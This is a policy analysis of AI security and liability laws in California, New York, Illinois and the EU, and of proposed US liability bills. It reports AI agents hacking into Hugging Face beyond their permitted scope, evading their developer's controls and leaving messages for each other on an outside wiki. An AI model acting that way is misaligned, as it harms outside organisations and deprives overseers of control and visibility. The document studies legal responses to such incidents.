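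A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

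SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. On RAND's five-level scale, a developer that promised SL2 and achieved it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could owe a penalty. This gives developers a reason to promise little or to write vaguely. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can promise little without saying anything false.

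A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore narrow its protection against insiders, as it did in May 2025, but it would have to explain why. Developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, and they have the best reason to do so in the passages on model weights.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

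- **Weights:** Someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- **Loss of control:** The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
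- **Deception:** A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But if a spy copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

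The Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the first three categories, since it caused no reported injury and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion. It may fall within the fourth because OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI or that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries, which are confidential, might have given the state some warning, but their value depends on how candidly a developer assesses itself.

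The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but they face no fine under the law if they don't.

SB 53 gives victims no claim for compensation, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. In a negligence case, a victim could cite a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of carelessness. Negligence per se would be harder to establish, partly because the developer wrote its own standard. The legislature was also concerned with disasters, so a court might decide that the statute was not meant to prevent a smaller loss.

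### The stronger bill that California rejected

California's legislature had passed a much more demanding bill in 2024, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required a developer to have reasonable cybersecurity protections before it started training a covered model. The protections would have had to suit the risks, including attacks by sophisticated groups. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

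Under the bill, the attorney general could have sought the main penalties for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30%. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

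Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger because smaller, specialised models might be just as harmful, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

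After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Their report emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then incorporated the group's findings into SB 53. Late amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

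SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, so it did not resolve Newsom's first objection. It changed the duties more, replacing SB 1047's requirement for reasonable security with a requirement that developers describe their security. It also stopped linking the size of the penalty to the cost of the model.

### New York: a law run by the banks' supervisor

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, according to National Law Review. She signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers now face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation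 and up to $3 million for each later one.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and four kinds of incident as SB 53, and almost the same list of topics for the framework. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", which makes a vague framework riskier. They must also report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did.

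The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that enforces Part 500 against banks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. It can also make rules to implement the Act, and may consider requiring additional reporting, such as information after an incident.

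The Act expressly denies victims a right to sue over violations. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, such as a thief who stole the model's weights.

### Illinois: outside auditors from 2028

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights, from 1 January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also notes that many of the law's main duties start in 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes a stricter and earlier duty, writing that developers must adopt safeguards for their weights from 1 January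 2027.

The main addition is an annual independent audit, also starting in 2028. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

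The audit partly corrects the weakness of a self-written framework, because an outsider checks whether the developer keeps its promises. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI had not yet applied a planned security setting to two employees' devices. An auditor could report such a gap if the developer had promised the setting in its framework. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promises are strong enough.

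The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year.

Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois also uses the same four categories of incident as the other two states, so it doesn't require developers to report a theft of weights that injures nobody either.

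### The European Union: an adequate level of security

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for providers. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider with inadequate security can therefore violate the Act regardless of what it has promised.

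The Act does not define "adequate". The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detail in a chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

A developer that signs the Code first sets a security goal naming the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the developer should expect. The developer then takes measures to meet the goal, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored weights, a register of every device that holds them, sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, and independent security reviews. It can replace a measure the Code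 lists with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code's security commitment ends once the developer makes a model's weights publicly available, which gives developers an incentive to publish their weights to escape the duty. The state laws have the same gap, because their frameworks need to cover only "unreleased" weights. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download.

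The Code requires reports in more cases than the state laws do. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model's own escape, even if nobody is injured. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

It is less certain how far the EU rules cover models that a developer uses only internally, because the Act regulates models that providers place on the European market. OpenAI was selling one of the two models in the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, but used the other, a research model that did most of the hacking, only in-house.

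The table compares the four laws.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
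| **What security covers** | Unreleased weights; risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Models and physical infrastructure; internal-only models uncertain |
| **Standard** | The developer's own published framework | Same, described "in detail" | Same, with a yearly outside audit | "Adequate" cybersecurity; the Code lists measures |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
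| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for filing failures | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for filing failures | European Commission, through its AI Office |
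| **Can a victim sue under it?** | No | No | No | No; victims depend on national law |

### How the duties differ from those of banks

New York's Part 500 requires banks to have specific security controls, such as multi-factor authentication for everyone who uses their systems. None of the three state AI laws names any. The EU Code does, and several of its measures resemble those in Part 500, but it is voluntary and allows substitutes. RAND's experts largely agreed on what the lower security levels require, so a legislature could have required at least the measures in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the highest levels, which is an argument for flexibility there.

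A larger difference is that supervisors can inspect banks, which is how New York learned of most of Rocket Mortgage's incidents. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect AI developers. The RAISE Act places its new office in a department with experienced bank examiners, but it does not expressly let those examiners inspect AI developers. In Illinois, private auditors will do part of the inspection work.

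The EU comes closest to having a supervisor for AI developers. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require access to it, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). These powers include no express right to inspect a developer's premises. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

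None of the four laws requires an executive to certify a developer's security. At a New York bank, both the security chief and the highest-ranking executive must sign each year. A large AI developer in New York has to name three contacts, and in Illinois the lead auditor signs the audit. The company can be fined for a false statement, but no manager has to check the defences before signing a claim about them. The signed statement in SB 1047 would have come much closer to the bank rule.

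### What a maximum fine would cost

The state penalties are very small for the companies they apply to. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue and a $3 million fine is less than 0.6%.

For a leading developer the share is far lower. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue in 2025 at about $13 billion. On that figure:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue |
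|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.008% |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.023% |
| European Union | $390 million | 3% |

OpenAI earned $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025. Nationstar Mortgage's $4.75 million settlement with New York was larger than any single penalty an AI developer could face under the three state laws.

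A developer could owe more if a court found several violations. Ten violations in New York would cost up to $28 million, with up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine. None of the laws specifies how to count violations. If a developer neglects a promised control for a year, a court could treat that as one violation or many.

The earlier theft example shows how little these fines change a developer's incentives. In that example, a security measure costing $20 million a year saved the developer an expected $10 million a year by reducing the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. If a $1 million fine were certain to follow a theft, the expected saving would rise to $10.01 million. A $390 million fine would raise it to $13.9 million, still less than the measure costs.

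The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. These orders are a stronger threat than fines, because losing European sales of a leading model could cost much more than 3% of turnover. Before issuing such an order, the Commission would normally hold talks in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Commission can also fine providers for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers.

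### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two much older legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice had announced earlier that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet.

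The Commission has been more active, though it has not announced a fine. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

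The first known incident report from OpenAI concerned agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to leave messages for each other. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. The timing matters because Article 55 requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that providers must get their advanced models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them.

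In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the EU's new enforcement powers. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the European Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission would then have time to penalise a developer for an incident it had hidden, but such a long delay would weaken deterrence.

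## Proposals to make AI developers pay for security failures

Victims cannot sue under any of the four laws on frontier developers' security. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would help victims claim compensation. An older Senate bill and two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would do the same.

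Most of these proposals handle containment failures better than theft. A rule that makes developers pay for what their models do fits a model that escapes during a test, but it is less clear who should pay for what a model does under a thief's control. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, although sponsors can reintroduce it.

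### Extending hacking law to AI companies

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in late September 2026. It would amend section 1030, the federal hacking law, which is hard to apply to a containment failure because it requires intent. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable measures to prevent this. People who use agents would be liable for knowingly letting them recklessly cause damage through hacking. Murphy said company executives could go to prison.

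Roll Call describes the test for developers as reckless design, which is harder to prove than a "should have known" standard. A reckless developer knows about a risk and ignores it, whereas one that should have known about it may only have been careless. The lower standard would help victims, but it is unusually harsh for a crime that carries a prison sentence.

OpenAI might have been liable under either version, because it had seen warning signs and left safeguards off. If the bill had been in force, Hugging Face could probably have sued under section 1030.

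The bill would do less for victims of a stolen model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills, which is different from protecting the weights. A developer that built good limits into a model could meet this duty even if a thief later stole the model and removed those limits.

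On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but not that OpenAI had missed warning signs. It is unclear whether a stolen copy of a model would still count as the developer's agent.

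Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the bill was still a discussion draft on 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If so, a victim would have to prove what the model did and what harm followed, but apparently not that the developer was careless.

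The word "unintended" fits the July breach well, because OpenAI did not mean for its agents to attack Hugging Face. It is a poor fit for an attack with a stolen model, which the criminal intends even though the developer does not. The phrase more naturally describes a model acting on its own.

The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Such testing could have covered the internal research model that did most of the hacking in July. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

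The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force until a state passes it. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to persuade a judge of this. Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

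- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

Anyone who suffers such harm could sue, alone or in a class action. A state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

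*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives two main reasons for strict liability: frontier development remains risky even with safeguards, and victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The second reason applies just as much to smaller harms. The bill leaves those to existing law and would have given Hugging Face no claim.

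The thresholds also create arbitrary differences between victims. The bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over 12 months, so one victim's family could sue if those models had caused 99 other deaths in that period, but not if they had caused 98. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so a catastrophe large enough to trigger it could leave the developer unable to pay the damages.

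### Treating AI models as products

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, but courts have applied it inconsistently to software. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide.

The bill would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. These claims would often resemble negligence claims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes wording that makes a developer liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate (sufficiently close) cause of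 the harm. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claim can rest on the availability of a reasonable alternative design.

The federal and state attorneys general, individuals, and groups of individuals could sue under the bill. A company probably could too, because the bill's text, as reproduced by congress.wiki, defines a claimant as any person, and the summary refers to harm to businesses. Claimants would have four years to sue from when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

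Two features of the bill would help victims of containment failures. A company counts as a developer even if it built the system only for its own commercial use, so an internal research model is covered. The bill also applies to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sues afterwards, so Hugging Face could use it against OpenAI if Congress passed it soon enough.

The bill does less about theft. A person who substantially modifies an AI system, or intentionally misuses it, counts as a developer, so a thief who did either would be liable. If the original developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a victim could recover from the deployer. The bill has no corresponding rule that makes the original developer pay when the deployer is a criminal nobody can find.

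The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another template for states, lists factors for courts to consider in deciding whether a model is defective. One is whether the developer's security was sufficient to prevent theft of the weights. This is broader than the usual idea of a defect, because a model can work exactly as designed and still be easy to steal.

Victims would have to prove a defect under the state's product liability law, but the harm would not have to reach a catastrophic threshold. The bill would make a defect easier to prove by requiring developers to keep records of their models' behaviour and testing for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. Compliance with regulations or industry standards would not be a complete defence.

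A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense would not cover alterations the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

### A hospital attacked with a stolen model

Suppose a thief copies model weights from a developer that met every published security standard. The thief sells them to a criminal, who removes the safeguards and uses the model to disable a large hospital network's computers for two weeks. Nobody dies, the hospital network loses $50 million, and the police never find either offender.

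Attackers have already used AI against essential services. According to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the Senate hearing on 30 September that attackers had entered a water facility's control network with guidance from an AI model. The attack involved more than 2,800 attempts to use or obtain login credentials.

Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital network would probably lose because the developer could show it took reasonable care. The table shows the likely result under each proposal and, for comparison, Hugging Face's position after the July breach.

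| Proposal | Would the hospital network recover from the developer? | Would Hugging Face recover from OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawley-Murphy bill** | Probably not, if the model had reasonable safeguards before the theft | Probably |
| **CLAIM Act** | Uncertain; reasonable care is no defence, but a stolen copy may not be covered | Probably |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Probably not, because the criminal intended the attack | Probably |
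| **AI LEAD Act** | Probably not, unless it could prove that a defect caused the harm | Possibly, if it proved a defect or carelessness |
| **Strict liability model bill** | Probably, if the network is critical infrastructure | No; the harm was too small |
| **Product liability model bill** | Possibly, if the security was too weak despite meeting the standards | Possibly, if it proved a defect |

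The hospital network has its best chance under the institute's strict liability bill, because the developer's good security would not matter. With no deaths and losses far below $1 billion, the claim would depend on whether the attack had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure includes any asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on a state's public health. A network that provides much of a state's emergency care would probably qualify, but one small hospital might not.

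The developer could still argue that the theft was an intervening cause. The bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", which seems broad enough to cover harm caused by a stolen model, but the bill does not mention theft. It also excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. Stating in the bill that a third party's crime is no defence would remove the doubt.

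Under the product liability bill, the hospital network would have to argue that the published standards were too low for such a capable model. The developer would struggle to blame the removal of the safeguards, because that is a foreseeable result of theft. The bigger problem for the hospital network may be that product liability law usually covers injuries and damaged property but not lost income alone, so an injured patient could have a stronger claim than the network.

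Under any of these proposals, the hospital network would first have to learn whose model the criminal had used. The developer's records would not show what a stolen copy did on someone else's computers, and American state laws do not require developers to report a theft that has injured nobody.

The choice of rule also affects how much developers spend on security. In the earlier theft example, a security measure costing $20 million a year saved the developer an expected $10 million and everyone else $40 million. A developer that already met the standard of reasonable care would not buy the measure under a negligence rule, but it would buy it under the strict liability bill if all the harm to others counted as catastrophic and the developer could pay for that harm.

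### Models that developers release openly

Arnold warned in 2023 that a law that penalised developers only for theft of their weights would encourage them to publish the weights. Both of the institute's bills also cover open release. Under the strict liability bill, a developer that publishes weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of the release, including harm from models others derive from those weights. The product liability bill treats the developer as the manufacturer and has no five-year limit, but the victim must prove a defect.

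The strict liability bill still gives developers some incentive to publish model weights. Its general rule, which would apply to stolen weights, is not limited to foreseeable harm and has no set time limit. A developer could be liable for harm a criminal caused with a model seven years after its theft, but would probably owe nothing if it had published the model seven years earlier, because the five-year liability period for published weights would have ended. A developer that discovered a theft might publish the weights to start that period, unless courts also applied the general rule to published models. Applying the same time limit to stolen and published weights would solve this problem.

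葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Neither model bill would ban them, but unlimited liability for strangers' misuse could have a similar effect on the largest developers.

### Objections and replies

The Trump administration favours liability in principle but thinks existing law is enough. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this approach creates the conditions for conflicts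 over who will pay.

The main weakness in the administration's position is that existing law may leave victims without a claim. According to Stanciuc, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil pointed out that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable. This is a greater problem in hacking law than in negligence law, which might already help Hugging Face. Since the administration relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe, it has good reason to clarify when victims can win them.

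The White House also relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, AI executives signed a document stating that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and describing "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called the document "morally binding". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force later told companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

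Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the September hearing, said Congress had to make sure such promises were not "empty declarations". ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute, argued in a letter to Senate leaders that the government should set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Voluntary commitments may prevent some incidents, but they would not give the hospital network a right to compensation.

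Several Republican senators object that new rules could help China. At the hearing, Rick Scott stressed the need to remain competitive, and Joni Ernst said that America must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. But according to Senate Judiciary Committee material on the AI LEAD Act, companies could continue to innovate and would have an incentive to build safer systems. Hawley told the hearing that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room.

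The argument that regulation would help China is weaker for security rules than for other kinds of AI regulation. If a Chinese competitor stole a model's weights, the United States would lose some of its lead, so a rule that made theft harder could protect American companies. The AI LEAD Act also covers foreign developers, which would have to name an American agent to receive legal papers before offering a system in the country. That requirement would not help against a foreign thief, or against a foreign company with no assets that an American court could reach.

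The cost to smaller firms is a stronger objection to some proposals than to others. The AI LEAD Act applies to anyone who designs, codes or substantially modifies an AI system, so a startup could face the same kinds of claim as OpenAI. The institute's strict liability bill exempts startups and other firms that do not train or control frontier models. It also voids contract terms that would make them reimburse a frontier developer.

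The institute's product liability bill protects smaller firms less. It cancels similar contract terms, but it can hold distributors and deployers jointly liable for a defective model if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A victim could then collect the full award from a small deployer, which would have to recover the developer's share from the developer.

OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Congress on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but its statement did not endorse liability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the hearing. The company said the invitation had arrived only five days before.

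Republicans are also divided. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also override some state AI laws, whereas Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

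## Which parts of bank accountability fit AI developers

Supervisors check banks' security, fine banks for lapses and, in some countries, make them repay customers. Each of these tools relies on features of banking that AI developers may lack.

| | Bank fraud | Theft of model weights | Containment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is harmed** | Mostly the bank's customers | Mostly strangers, possibly years later | Mostly outside organisations |
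| **Size of the loss** | Usually visible on a bank statement | Unknown until someone misuses the copy | Partly countable, such as the cost of an investigation |
| **Who can trace it** | The bank and the customer | Possibly nobody | The developer, from its own logs |
| **Attacker** | Mostly criminals | Criminals, rivals, insiders and states | The developer's own model |
| **Agreed security standards** | Detailed | Broad agreement at the lower levels only | Few |
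| **Loss records** | Hundreds of thousands of claims a year in Britain alone | No publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025 | A few public cases, mostly from 2026 |

### Victims and losses

People harmed by a careless AI developer need compensation as much as a bank's customers do, but a repayment rule works only if there is a victim, a sum to repay and a firm that caused the loss. AI harms often lack at least one of these. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some harms, such as election interference, are not injuries or property damage that a court could value. Even when a victim can sue, a final judgment may take years.

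These difficulties are smaller for containment failures. The developer's logs can show which systems its model entered, and the owners of those systems can add up what they spent investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials. A legislature could make developers repay such costs promptly, up to a cap, without proof of carelessness. At present the victim has to negotiate. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of its agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

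A repayment rule would do little about stolen weights, because tracing the copy to its developer may be impossible. A fine for the security lapse is more practical.

Some victims could also have defended themselves better. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) describes an attacker who used commercial AI models to break into more than a hundred company websites, at a cost of a few tens of dollars per site. At a conference in New York, the head of Kraft Heinz said AI developers should bear more responsibility for such attacks, while the head of UPS said companies must also protect the data they collect. A repayment rule could exclude grossly negligent victims, as the British one does.

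### A numerical example

The earlier expression x + p(x)L shows how the size of the loss affects security spending. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a bank and an AI developer can each choose from the same five levels of security:

| Security spending a year (x) | Chance of a serious failure that year (p) |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% |
| $15 million | 5% |
| $40 million | 2% |
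| $100 million | 1% |
| $250 million | 0.5% |

A failure at the bank costs $300 million, all of which the bank must bear or repay. A containment failure at the developer costs $50 billion, of which only $150 million is the developer's own loss. Each firm chooses the level with the lowest total of spending and expected loss:

| Case | Loss the firm counts (L) | Spending it chooses | Expected harm a year |
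|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that repays everything | $300 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Developer that is liable for all the harm and can pay | $50 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| Judgment-proof developer with $5 billion in assets | $5 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Developer that faces only a $3 million fine | $153 million | $5 million | $5 billion |

The judgment-proof developer stops at $40 million of spending because its expected cost there is $140 million ($40 million plus 2% of $5 billion), compared with $150 million at the next level. Society would gain from the highest level, where an extra $210 million of spending would prevent $750 million of expected harm, but the developer cannot lose more than it has. An article in Noema says a company facing bankruptcy has "no further reason to care" about additional harm.

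A firm is judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds what it can pay, so the problem can arise with small companies as well as in catastrophes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services run by young companies with few assets and thousands of users. One systematic error could cost those users far more than the company could pay.

The $3 million fine would leave the developer's security spending at $5 million, the same as without a fine. A $390 million fine, about 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, would raise it only to $15 million. A penalty imposed after a failure would have to be almost $30 billion, six times the developer's assets, to make the developer choose the highest level of spending.

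A fine for inadequate security can be much smaller if a regulator imposes it before anything goes wrong. Without liability, the developer's cheapest option costs $20 million a year, and the highest level of security costs about $251 million. A yearly fine of just over $231 million would therefore make the developer comply, if inspectors always noticed a violation. If the developer were also liable for harm up to the value of its assets, a fine of just over $135 million would be enough. The developer could afford either fine, but both are far above the maximums in California, New York and Illinois. The regulator would also need to know which level of security to require.

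The strongest reason to copy bank supervision is that a developer with too little money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe can still pay a penalty for weak defences. Compensation alone works better for the bank, which can afford to cover the whole loss.

### Market pressure

Bank customers can move their money if they distrust a bank's security, although deposit insurance reduces their need to. Businesses that use AI can also switch suppliers, so developers have some commercial reason to be careful even without liability.

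Customers can put little pressure on AI developers that have few competitors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. According to CSIS, large customers accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

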